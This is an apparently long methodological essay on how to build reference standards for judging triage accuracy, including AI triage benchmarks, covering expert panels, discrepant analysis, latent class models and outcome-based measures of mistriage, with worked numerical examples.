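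It therefore makes sense to record each member's answer before the discussion starts, so the designer can see how often members changed their minds and whether they usually moved towards the same person. Bertens and colleagues suggest checking the discussion itself by giving the panel a sample of cases again without showing its first answers. Only 17 of the 81 studies reported any kappa or percent agreement for their panels.

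Many studies give readers too little information to judge the panel. Bertens and colleagues found that 83% left out something important about the method, and only 36% explained how the panel handled disagreements. This matters because the choice of rule alone moved the AI's apparent sensitivity between 69% and 94% in the example. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) list 20 items that researchers should report about expert assessments. The 30 published studies they checked omitted a third of these items on average.

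Some researchers drop the cases on which the experts disagree. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* strongly advises against this because it removes the hardest cases and inflates accuracy. Suppose two clinicians disagree on 254 cases, which include 102 of the 400 emergencies, and an AI catches 60% of those 102 but 95% of the emergencies on which the clinicians agree. Its true sensitivity is 86%, but it scores 94% when the disputed cases are dropped. Dropping them would do little damage if the AI found them no harder than the others, but a designer can't check whether that is true after dropping them.

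### Panels that see the AI's answer

A panel that knows what the AI advised may give that advice too much weight, which researchers call incorporation bias. The effect can be large even if the panel usually keeps its own view. For example, if an AI tosses a coin for each vignette, and a single clinician sees the result and switches to the AI's answer in a third of their disagreements, the AI's measured sensitivity would be 77%, although its true sensitivity is 50%.

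In the more recent review, 18% of studies gave the experts the result of the test under evaluation. This could help, because experts with more information might make better diagnoses. The reviewers could not predict which effect would usually be larger, and they recommend withholding the result as the conservative choice. That seems right for triage benchmarks, where the AI has only the vignette and its answer gives the panel no new facts about the patient.

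When the result might help, Bertens and colleagues recommend staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without it and again after seeing it. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the result swayed the panel. Only two of the 81 studies they reviewed did this.

An AI or app can also influence a panel through the case notes. *Taking a closer look*, a German trial of an app for urgent care, compared physicians' diagnoses with those of a committee of three experienced family doctors. The trial sensibly kept the committee from knowing which patients were in the control group, showed it the cases in random order, and had two members first review each case independently. But the case notes included a medical history that the app had summarized. If the app failed to ask about a symptom, the committee may not have known about it.

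### Rechecking only the disagreements

After scoring an AI, a researcher may want to ask a second clinician about its apparent mistakes, since some are probably mistakes in the reference standard. In the single-clinician example, the AI and the clinician differ on 226 of the 2,000 vignettes. The second clinician decides only those 226, and the researcher keeps the shared answer for the rest. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis.

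The procedure is equivalent to a majority vote among the AI and two clinicians. The AI's answer counts as correct if the first clinician agrees with it or, failing that, if the second does. In a vote of three clinicians, the AI would have to match at least two of them.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe a study of narrowed coronary arteries in which researchers re-evaluated the reference results only where they conflicted with the new scan. Such a review can only increase agreement, because it can turn an apparent error by the new test into a correct answer but leaves unchanged the cases where the test and the reference already agree.

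The next table compares the apparent sensitivity of four hypothetical AIs under three methods. The "weaker" AI has a specificity of 90%, and the last AI copies every answer from the first clinician, who is one of the three voters.

| AI | True sensitivity | One clinician | Majority of three clinicians | Rechecking disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, independent errors | 95% | 78% | 92% | 95% |
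| Weaker, independent errors | 80% | 67% | 78% | 84% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Copies the first clinician | 85% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Discrepant analysis gives the right score for the good AI, to the nearest percentage point, because that AI and the first clinician rarely make the same mistake. Only 7 of the 1,774 answers they share are wrong. But it overstates the scores of the weaker AI and the coin, the coin's by 15 points, and it involves no recheck of the AI that copies the first clinician. Using the majority answer of three clinicians as the reference gives a score within three points of the true one for all four.

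Subtil and colleagues also found that discrepant analysis could do well, despite its bad reputation. In their main scenario, the new test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the two reference tests each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, prevalence is 10%, and errors are independent. Their formulas give the new test an apparent sensitivity of 94% with discrepant analysis, 85% with the "both" rule, 56% with one reference test and 49% with the "either" rule. Discrepant analysis was also among the best methods for specificity, and was the best overall except in some limited cases.

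But the result depends on conditions that a researcher usually cannot check. When the new test and the first reference test tended strongly enough to miss the same patients, the "both" rule gave a better estimate of sensitivity. Subtil and colleagues also note that discrepant analysis overestimates accuracy more often than the other methods, and that in medicine this is more serious than underestimating it. For a safety benchmark, a four-point error that hides missed emergencies could be worse than a larger error in the other direction.

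Alonzo and Pepe used chlamydia results from 324 specimens to evaluate an antigen test. The test detected 20 of the 23 specimens that were positive by culture, a sensitivity of 87%. It disagreed with culture on ten specimens, and letting a DNA test decide those ten raised the sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92%. The composite standard counts a specimen as infected if either the culture or the DNA test is positive, even if the antigen test and culture agreed. Against that standard, the sensitivity was 24 out of 29, or 83%.

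The gap between 92% and 83% comes partly from two infected specimens that both the antigen test and the culture had missed. Discrepant analysis would not have found them, because it does not retest the 294 specimens that were negative on both. If the DNA test had found nine infections among those specimens instead of two, the composite estimate would have fallen to 67%, while discrepant analysis would still have given 92%. In a triage benchmark, the equivalent cases are emergencies that both the AI and the clinician consider harmless. Reviewing only the cases where the two disagree would miss these errors, which are among the most important for a safety test to find.

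Retesting everything is expensive, but researchers can retest a random sample of the agreements instead of all of them. Alonzo and Pepe show how to weight such a sample. In their data, retesting only half of the specimens that were negative on both tests would have made the standard error of the sensitivity estimate 15% larger. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that some versions of discrepant analysis also recheck a sample of the agreements, but they consider it an open question whether this removes enough of the bias. The method is easier to defend if the AI's vote doesn't count toward the final answer. For the 2,000 vignettes, a researcher could send all 226 disagreements and a random half of the 1,774 agreements to two more clinicians, without showing them any earlier answers. The original clinician and the two new ones would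 decide each case by majority, and each sampled agreement would count twice.

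## Can the pattern of disagreement reveal who is right?

A majority vote counts every clinician's answer equally. But if two clinicians nearly always agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably making most of the mistakes and deserves less weight. A latent class model can correct for this without anyone knowing the right answers. It treats the true answer to each vignette as unobserved, or latent, and uses the pattern of answers across the whole set to estimate how common emergencies are, how often each clinician errs, and how likely each vignette is to be an emergency.

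Inferring who is right from the pattern of disagreement works well if the clinicians err independently. If they share mistakes, the estimates can be badly wrong even when the statistical model fits the data perfectly.

### From votes to probabilities

Take the three clinicians from the previous section, each with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and a set in which 20% of vignettes are emergencies. Suppose two of them call a vignette an emergency and the third does not. Either the third has missed an emergency, or the other two have both raised a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

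Emergency: 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.0217

Not an emergency: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0019

The chance of an emergency is therefore 0.0217 / 0.0236, or 92%, as in the previous section's table. The same calculation gives the 10% for a lone alarm, 0.0038 / (0.0038 + 0.0361).

The majority's answer is more likely to be right when the clinicians are equally good, but it may not be when some are better than others. Suppose one clinician has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, while the other two each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If only the best clinician raises an alarm, the chance of an emergency is 57%, even though the other two disagree. If only one of the weaker clinicians raises an alarm, the chance is 3%.

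In practice nobody knows these error rates, so the model looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. Let yₖ be 1 if clinician k says "emergency" and 0 otherwise. The probability of one vignette's set of answers is:

P(y) = p × Πₖ Seₖ^yₖ (1 − Seₖ)^(1 − yₖ) + (1 − p) × Πₖ (1 − Spₖ)^yₖ Spₖ^(1 − yₖ)

Here Π means "multiply over all clinicians". Multiplying P(y) over all vignettes gives the likelihood, which the best estimates make as large as possible.

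### The estimation loop

There is a circular problem here, because calculating the error rates requires the true answers, and inferring the true answers requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with it by alternating between the two:

1. Guess how likely each vignette is to be an emergency, for example from the share of clinicians who said so.
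2. Use these guesses as weights to calculate the prevalence and each clinician's error rates. A vignette with a two-thirds chance counts as two thirds of an emergency and one third of a non-emergency.
3. Use the new prevalence and error rates to recalculate each vignette's chance of being an emergency, as above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the three equally good clinicians, this loop estimates sensitivity at 80% after one round, 83% after two and 84% after three, before settling at the true 85%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm slow but sure. However, it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) ran their models from 100 random starting points in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*.

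### Why two clinicians are not enough

Two clinicians can produce four patterns of answers: both raise an alarm, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. The model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each clinician's sensitivity and specificity.

Many different explanations therefore fit the same data. Suppose that, of 2,000 vignettes, both clinicians flag 293, each flags another 127 alone, and neither flags the remaining 1,453. All three rows below predict exactly those counts:

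| Prevalence | Both clinicians' sensitivity | Both clinicians' specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 100% | 92% |
| 20% | 85% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% |

The clinicians never miss an emergency in the top row, but miss nearly a third of emergencies in the bottom row. More vignettes would not help to choose between the rows.

Adding a third clinician would make it possible to tell the rows apart. Three clinicians can produce eight patterns of answers, which provide seven independent numbers, matching the model's seven unknowns. If the third clinician has the same error rates as the others, the expected number of unanimous alarms is 283 for the top row, 246 for the middle row and 204 for the bottom row.

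All three clinicians have to answer the same vignettes, though. If a hundred clinicians took part but only two read each vignette, the three rows would still fit equally well. That rules out most of the HealthBench data, which rarely have more than two graders per case.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found another way to manage with two raters, by using two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three numbers, for a total of six. If each rater's accuracy is the same in both populations, the second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, so there are also six unknowns. Suppose the two clinicians also read 1,000 vignettes from a second source and each flags 450 of them. The number flagged by both should then be 406 if the top row is correct, 363 if the middle row is correct and 314 if the bottom row is correct.

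The extra assumption is a strong one for triage. Emergencies may be more obvious among patients who arrive by ambulance than among people who ask a chatbot for advice, so the same clinician could have a different sensitivity in each group. The estimates can also be very imprecise. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis of 411 American burglary and car theft trials that treated the judge and the jury as two raters and the two crimes as two populations. The estimated share of innocent defendants whom judges would convict was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

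### How agreement becomes a measure of accuracy

For three raters, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives formulas that give the same estimates directly, without the loop. The formulas show which information in the data the model uses.

The starting point is the covariance of two clinicians' answers, which is the share of vignettes that both flag minus the share that both would flag if their answers were unrelated. When their errors are independent, it follows from Pepe and Janes's equations that:

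Covariance of clinicians 1 and 2 = p(1 − p) × (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1) × (Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1)

In the example, each clinician flags 21% of vignettes and any two both flag 14.65%. The covariance is 0.1465 − 0.21² = 0.1024, which equals 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. Under conditional independence, only the true answer can make two clinicians agree more than chance would, so they agree strongly only if both are accurate.

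Multiplying clinician 1's covariances with the other two, and dividing by the covariance between those two, cancels out the others' accuracy:

(c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃ = p(1 − p) × (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)² = 0.1024

The square root of this is 0.32. The prevalence has to come from the agreement of all three clinicians at once. Let T be the average, over all vignettes, of (y₁ − 0.21)(y₂ − 0.21)(y₃ − 0.21), which is 0.0492 here. Then:

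V = T / √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = 1.5

p = 1/2 − √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.2

Se₁ = 0.21 + 0.32 × √((1 − p)/p) = 0.85

Sp₁ = 1 − 0.21 + 0.32 × √(p/(1 − p)) = 0.95

Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence, p, depends only on V. One explanation is that V equals (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), the skewness of a yes-or-no variable. V is zero when half the vignettes are emergencies and grows as emergencies become rarer.

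The same data also fit a prevalence of 80% and clinicians with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 15%. This is the same solution with the labels "emergency" and "not an emergency" swapped. Analysts exclude it by assuming that clinicians do better than guessing. The assumption is reasonable, but analysts need it because the answers alone cannot establish which group of cases is the emergencies.

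### What happens when errors are shared

The formulas attribute all agreement beyond chance to accuracy. But clinicians may also agree because they trained in the same hospital, follow the same guideline or are misled by the same detail in a vignette. Differences in severity between cases have a similar effect, because clinicians tend to miss the same mild-looking ones.

Pepe and Janes tested the model on three hearing tests with 666 sets of results, for which a gold standard was available. The model did not use the gold standard:

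| Positive hearing tests | Number of results | Impaired, according to the model | Actually impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 207 | 99% | 63% |
| 2 | 152 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 145 | 16% | 30% |
| 0 | 162 | 0.9% | 23% |

The model overestimated the tests' sensitivities (76 to 90%, when they were really 62 to 75%) and their specificities (69 to 87%, when they were really 46 to 64%). The three tests' results could not have revealed these errors, because the model's seven unknowns can reproduce the seven numbers in those results exactly. A perfect fit with three raters is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

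This matters for anyone who is short of clinicians and thinks of adding AI models as extra raters. Two models trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes. Suppose two AI models each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the third rater is a clinician with 85% and 95%. The next table gives the latent class estimates at a prevalence of 20% if the second AI copies the first on none, half or all of the vignettes and otherwise errs independently:

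| Vignettes on which the second AI copies the first | Each AI's estimated sensitivity and specificity | Clinician's estimated sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 90% | 85%, 95% |
| Half | 91%, 96% | 67%, 92% |
| All | 100%, 100% | 58%, 91% |

The clinician is the best of the three raters but is ranked worst once the AI models share enough errors. In the bottom row, the statistical model has taken the AI models' answers as the truth.

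### Can the data expose the problem?

With four or more raters, a researcher can partly check for shared errors. Four raters provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so a model that assumes independence can fail to fit. The researcher can also add terms for dependence between particular raters, but 15 numbers are too few to estimate every such term. A separate covariance for each of the six pairs, among emergencies and again among non-emergencies, would add 12 unknowns and bring the total to 21.

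The researcher then has to decide which raters share errors and how. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the data often can't settle this when there are only a few tests. Models with different dependence structures may fit about equally well, yet the wrong structure gives biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In the middle row of the table above, for example, two AI models that share errors produce exactly the same data as two more accurate AI models that don't share errors, combined with a less accurate clinician. Adding raters helps only slowly. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a guide to studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

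Standard checks of fit do not help much either. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three real studies and found that the checks often miss important violations of independence at the usual sample sizes (*Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*).

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. They ran 504 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each and fitted a model that assumes the tests err independently. One common check compares each pair's correlation in the data with the correlation the model predicts. This check picked out the error-sharing pair in only 12% of data sets, but flagged the two unrelated tests in 65%.

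This happens because the model fits most closely whichever pair agrees most. In one typical scenario, the two related tests agreed on 87% of cases, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model overstated the accuracy of the related tests, which brought its predicted agreement between them to 86%. But this distorted the other estimates. The predicted agreement between the unrelated tests fell to 79%, below the actual 82%, so they looked like the problem. The check worked when the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones.

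Across all the scenarios, the model overestimated the related tests' sensitivity by a median of 9 percentage points. Its 95% credible intervals for these sensitivities should usually have contained the true value, but did so about 18% of the time. With 5,000 cases, they did so only about 5% of the time, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the truth.

Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated hidden patient characteristics that affect two tests at once, and found that ignoring them usually caused little bias unless their effect was strong. Subtil and colleagues found that a latent class model that wrongly assumed independence could still do better than the fixed rules for combining tests. In their main scenario, it did so at almost every level of dependence they tried, provided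 the tests shared errors only on patients who had the condition. Shared false alarms did more damage because only 10% of the patients had the condition.

So the model can be useful even if the assumption is not exactly true. But the strength of the dependence matters, and it is hard to judge from the answers alone. In triage, an unusual presentation could easily have a strong effect on every clinician who reads the vignette.

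### What does the model mean by "emergency"?

A model that describes the raters' answers perfectly may still be wrong about which cases are emergencies. In the earlier example, 40 emergencies look harmless to every clinician. If each clinician flags 5% of those, the same share as for non-emergencies, and 94% of the other 360, overall sensitivity stays at 85%.

A latent class model will fit these data perfectly, however many clinicians take part. It divides the vignettes into the 360 that look like emergencies and the 1,640 that don't, so it estimates the prevalence at 18% and the clinicians' sensitivity at 94%. With three clinicians, about 1,406 vignettes get no alarm from any of them. The model's probabilities imply that practically none of these are emergencies, but about 34 are.

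Now add an AI that can recognize the hidden emergencies. It flags 95% of all emergencies, including 38 of the hidden ones, and has a specificity of 95%:

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinician | 85% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| AI | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The AI finds many more emergencies than the clinicians at the same rate of false alarms. But in the model's estimates, the AI's sensitivity is only one percentage point higher than the clinicians' and its specificity is two points lower, because the model counts the AI's 38 best catches as false alarms.

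Spencer, building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, shows that this kind of mismatch makes error rates look too low under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that, within each latent class, the raters' answers are unrelated to the truth. That holds for the clinicians here but not for the AI, which can tell the hidden emergencies from the mild cases.

Spencer also gives a real example, in which researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about failing or near-failing grades in three differently worded questions, then compared the answers with university records. A latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of the people who had received such a grade, but according to the records it missed 26%. Presumably many of those who forgot or hid a bad grade did so all three times, so the model had identified the people who would report one rather than everyone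 who had received one.

In other applications it is not clear what the true class should be. In the trials that Spencer describes, a defendant might have committed the crime even though there isn't enough evidence to prove it, and so be guilty in one sense but not in another. A latent class model can't show which sense of "guilty" to use, or which sense of the "right" triage level. If the clinicians all follow the same handbook, the latent class will be close to the handbook's triage level.

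Medical tests can also measure related but different things. Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, combined three tests in 143 women in Cameroon: microscopy for parasite eggs in urine, a DNA test on genital swabs and an examination for genital lesions. They define the latent class as genital disease, but acknowledge that the urine test mainly detects active shedding of eggs. The condition underlying all three results may be infection with the parasite rather than genital disease.

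Raters who apply different standards cause a similar problem. *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, a study of 61 people who assessed tooth wear, found several groups whose members seemed to share an idea of what counts as a case. The largest group, with 15 members, gave positive ratings 72% of the time on average, while another gave them 47% of the time. If most of the raters came from one group, a latent class model would tend to fit that group's standard and count other raters' departures from it as error.

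The same would happen to the two clinicians who agree that a patient has an 8% chance of an emergency but refer patients above different thresholds. If most of the panel used the 5% threshold, the model would probably classify the patient as an emergency and rate the clinician with the 10% threshold as prone to missing emergencies. It might report a 92% chance of an emergency. That figure is the chance that the vignette belongs to a class defined by the panel's referral habits, while the patient's medical risk is still 8%.

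### More than two levels

Dawid and Skene's model also works with more than two possible answers. Each clinician then has a table of error rates that shows how likely they are to choose each answer, given the true one. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists examining teeth, both tasks similar to triage. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, explains how to extend the model to raters who each see only some of the cases.

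The number of unknowns grows quickly. On a five-level scale, each clinician has 20 error rates, so three clinicians have 60, and the shares of cases at the five levels add four more unknowns. For the 34 Swedish ambulance nurses who each sorted 30 cases into four colours, 411 unknowns would have to be estimated from 1,020 answers. Each nurse saw an average of only seven or eight cases per colour, which is too few to estimate that nurse's error rates with any confidence.

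Small benchmarks have this problem even with two levels. In a set of 60 vignettes like those in the worked example, about 7 would get three alarms, 4 would get two, 7 would get one and 41 would get none. Changing a single answer could noticeably shift the estimates.

The basic model also ignores the order of the levels. Before it is fitted to data, it treats a clinician who confuses levels 1 and 5 as no less plausible than one who confuses levels 2 and 3. A model with fewer parameters would place each case on a continuous scale of urgency and give each clinician a set of thresholds, much as researchers did for the telephone triage nurses. For five levels, it needs only four thresholds and a measure of inconsistency per clinician. But it assumes that clinicians see the same underlying urgency and differ only in where they set their thresholds and how consistently they judge.

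### How to make the model more reliable

One remedy is to model the shared errors, using outside knowledge of where they are likely to occur. Asselineau and colleagues compared five tests for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, in samples from 623 patients. Three of the tests detected the bacterium through similar immune reactions, so the researchers suspected they would make the same mistakes. A model with independent errors fitted badly, and one with errors shared across all five tests was better but still inadequate. The model with a shared term for only the three similar tests fitted best. It narrowly passed the overall checks, but separate checks still found unexplained dependence in two pairs of tests. A triage study could similarly include a shared term for nurses from one hospital or for AI models from one developer.

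The results depend on which tests the model treats as related. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reported large improvements over the independence model when the related tests were specified in advance. When the model instead allowed every pair to be related and used statistical penalties to shrink unnecessary terms, it worked reasonably well if errors were shared within only one class. With more complicated patterns, the calculation often failed to converge. In one of Subtil and colleagues' comparisons, adding dependence that didn't exist caused slightly larger errors than ignoring dependence that did.

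Prior information can help too. If earlier research had established that clinicians like these have a specificity of about 95%, that would be enough to select the middle row in the table for two clinicians. But the data fit every row equally well, so they could not correct a mistaken prior. The estimate would depend heavily on whether the earlier research applied to these clinicians and vignettes.

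Adding raters makes the estimates more precise and lets researchers model more of the dependence between raters, especially if the new ones come from different hospitals, professions or countries. But it doesn't help identify emergencies that look harmless to all of them. Pepe and Janes argue that the estimates always depend on some assumption that the data can't check, however many tests there are. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they conclude that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence partly with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For triage, that would mean deciding what counts as an emergency before fitting the model. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review, found that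 published studies often gave too little information about how well their models fitted.

The most convincing remedy is to find out the truth for some cases. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, in which verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the example with the hidden emergencies, a researcher could check a random 200 of the 1,406 vignettes that no clinician flagged. About five would be emergencies, whereas the model predicts none.

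The check has to use better evidence than another reading of the same text, because a fourth clinician would probably be misled in the same way. For a real patient, that evidence could be what happened next, but an invented patient has no later history.

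## Can what happened to the patient settle the matter?

A panel of clinicians can be unanimous and wrong, but a patient who stops breathing ten minutes after triage was clearly an urgent case, whatever a panel would have said. Researchers therefore often judge triage decisions by outcomes instead of opinions. These outcomes include death, intensive care, hospital admission, urgent treatment, and the number of tests and treatments a patient received. Hospitals already record them, so researchers can check millions of triage decisions without asking anyone to reread the cases.

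Outcomes are good evidence of missed emergencies but much weaker evidence that a patient did not need urgent care, partly because urgent care changes the outcome. Kuriyama, Urushidani and Nakayama (2017), who reviewed how researchers validate triage scales, note that a substitute measure that accurately predicts urgency is difficult to define.

### How Kaiser Permanente turned records into triage levels

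Sax and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt for ESI. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at hospitals in the Kaiser Permanente health system in Northern California.

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses on the team first ranked interventions by how critical they were. The top group, called "lifesaving" below, includes a breathing tube, a blood transfusion or a transfer to intensive care, surgery or the heart catheter laboratory, all within an hour of arrival. It also includes death in the department. The next group, called "critical" below, includes breathing support through a mask and certain drugs. A computer program combined these interventions with a count of ESI resources and judged the nurse's level:

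| Nurse's level | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Fewer than two resources and no lifesaving or critical intervention |
| 2 | A lifesaving intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A lifesaving or critical intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, any listed intervention or hospital admission | No resources |
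| 5 | Any resource, any listed intervention or hospital admission | |

The team refined these rules on more than 400 records. They then read 200 random records without seeing the program's verdicts, and agreed with it 96% of the time. The disagreements involved things that records capture badly, such as pain, long consultations and social problems. But the same eight people had written the rules, so the 96% mainly shows that the program applies their definition as they would.

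By this definition, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients. Many of these errors were trivial. For example, a level 5 patient who had a single X-ray counts as under-triaged. Sax and colleagues therefore also counted "meaningful" errors. Under-triage was meaningful if a patient at level 3 or 4 had a lifesaving or critical intervention, or if a patient at level 5 had any listed intervention or used at least two resources. Over-triage was meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 used no resources before going home.

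| | All errors | Share of visits | Meaningful errors | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 176,131 | 3.3% | 57,794 | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 1,537,129 | 28.9% | 373,958 | 7.0% |

So the same records give an error rate of 32% or 8%, depending on which errors seem worth counting.

The choice of cut-off matters just as much for the sickest patients. Nurses under-triaged 60.9% of those who had a lifesaving intervention, but most of these patients were at level 2, which is still a high priority, and only 14.1% were at levels 3 to 5. Some of the cases are hard to excuse, such as stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were put at level 4.

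Other cases are less clear. In 24,181 visits, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged because they received a critical drug. In about half of these visits, the drug was concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar fell during the wait, the nurse may have chosen the right level for the patient's condition at triage.

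The figure for over-triage is even weaker. Suppose a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient with a sudden, severe headache because it could be a bleed in the brain. If a CT scan is clear and the patient goes home with tablets, the program counts this as over-triage because the patient used only one resource. But a level 2 patient who was never in danger counts as correctly triaged if a physician orders a blood test and an X-ray.

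### Does under-triage delay care?

A record-based definition of under-triage would be more convincing if the patients it identifies received worse care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, looked for delays among 5,929 patients from the same hospitals. Each had subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or STEMI (a major type of heart attack). The program classified 36.7% of them as under-triaged.

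The table compares under-triaged patients with correctly triaged ones, after adjustment for factors such as age, vital signs and main symptom. Times are in minutes.

| | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Aortic dissection | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 915 | 480 | 4,534 |
| Share at level 3 | 39% | 30% | 16% |
| Time to order the main test | 15 vs 13 | 46 vs 37 | Less than 1 minute apart |
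| Time to order a blood pressure drug or beta-blocker | 118 vs 85 | 48 vs 31 | |
| Time in the department | 150 vs 143 | 359 vs 295 | |

(The article's opening summary swaps the two drug delays.) The clearest result is for aortic dissection, where under-triaged patients spent about an hour longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. For subarachnoid haemorrhage, the difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Patients with less typical symptoms are also harder for physicians to diagnose, so the triage level may not have caused all the delay. The study did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone.

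Under-triage made almost no difference to how soon heart attack patients got an electrocardiogram (ECG), because these departments quickly give one to anyone who might be having a heart attack. The harm from a wrong triage level therefore depends on what else the hospital does to catch the error, and someone whom a chatbot tells to stay at home doesn't have that backup.

This study also exposed faults in the program. When two of the researchers checked a sample of records by hand, they agreed with over 95% of the program's classifications of under-triage and correct triage, but with less than half of its classifications of over-triage. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some of the heart attacks, so nurses rightly assigned level 1 and the patients went straight to the catheter laboratory. Because these patients had little treatment in the emergency department, the program classified them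 as over-triaged. The researchers dropped the over-triage category from their analysis. Their check shows that a department's records can contain little evidence of how urgent a case was. The 28.9% in the first study may not be equally wrong, since these patients were unusual.

The other fault is circularity. If a level 2 patient with a heart attack reaches the catheter laboratory after 50 minutes, the program classifies the case as under-triage because a lifesaving intervention took place within an hour. If the same patient gets there after 70 minutes, the program classifies level 2 as correct. A hospital could therefore improve its measured triage accuracy by treating heart attacks more slowly. Sax and colleagues recognized the problem and did not compare total time in the department for these patients.

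### A physician's verdict at the end of the visit

A person who knows the outcome can avoid some of these mechanical errors. At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, nurses assigned an ESI level on arrival and the treating physician entered another after the visit. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) used the physician's level as the reference standard for 96,071 visits. They merged levels 1 and 2, and levels 4 and 5, because confusing 4 with 5 makes little difference to a patient's care.

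The nurses assigned the wrong level to 17% of patients. The published percentages imply about 9% under-triage and 8% over-triage, whereas the Kaiser Permanente program found almost nine over-triaged patients for each under-triaged one. The hospitals and the number of levels differ, but different definitions of mistriage probably explain much of the contrast. Sax and colleagues report that earlier estimates of mistriage with ESI ranged from 12% to 45%, depending on how researchers defined it.

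To validate the physicians' levels, Hinson and colleagues showed that under-triaged patients were more likely to need admission or have a critical outcome than correctly triaged patients given the same level by nurses. This is weaker support than it seems, because the physicians already knew who needed admission when they chose the level, so level and admission were bound to be related. The nurse's level had also guided the patient's care, and the article does not describe hiding it from the physicians.

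### How much of the outcome could anyone have foreseen?

Triage nurses have a few minutes and no test results, so they can't predict some of what happens later. *Ability of triage nurses to predict, at the time of triage* (Afnan, Netke and colleagues, 2020) pooled seven studies in which nurses predicted whether 12,282 patients would need admission. Their predictions had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 83%. Hospitals admitted 63% of the patients nurses predicted would be admitted and 12% of those they predicted would be discharged.

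Nurses did worse at spotting admissions in routine work. In *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues (2025) analysed 134,891 predictions from a community hospital in Ontario and found a sensitivity of only 37% and a specificity of 94%. Sensitivity was low partly because these nurses predicted admission for only about 10% of patients, compared with about a third in the pooled studies. Individual nurses' sensitivity ranged from 0 to 100%.

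The Ontario researchers tried to allow for physicians' mistakes by also counting patients who went home but needed admission within 30 days. Excluding these patients raised the sensitivity only to 39%, so wrong discharges are not the main reason it was low.

If admission were the reference standard for a triage benchmark, each of these failed predictions would count as an error. Some would reflect poor judgment, but others would occur because nobody had the relevant facts at triage. An AI that read the same notes would lack those facts too.

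Admission also isn't the same as urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home that evening, while a frail patient who can no longer cope at home may need a bed but can safely wait for it. *Comparing complaint-based triage scales* argues more generally that such substitute outcomes reflect how severe a disease is more than how urgently it needs care.

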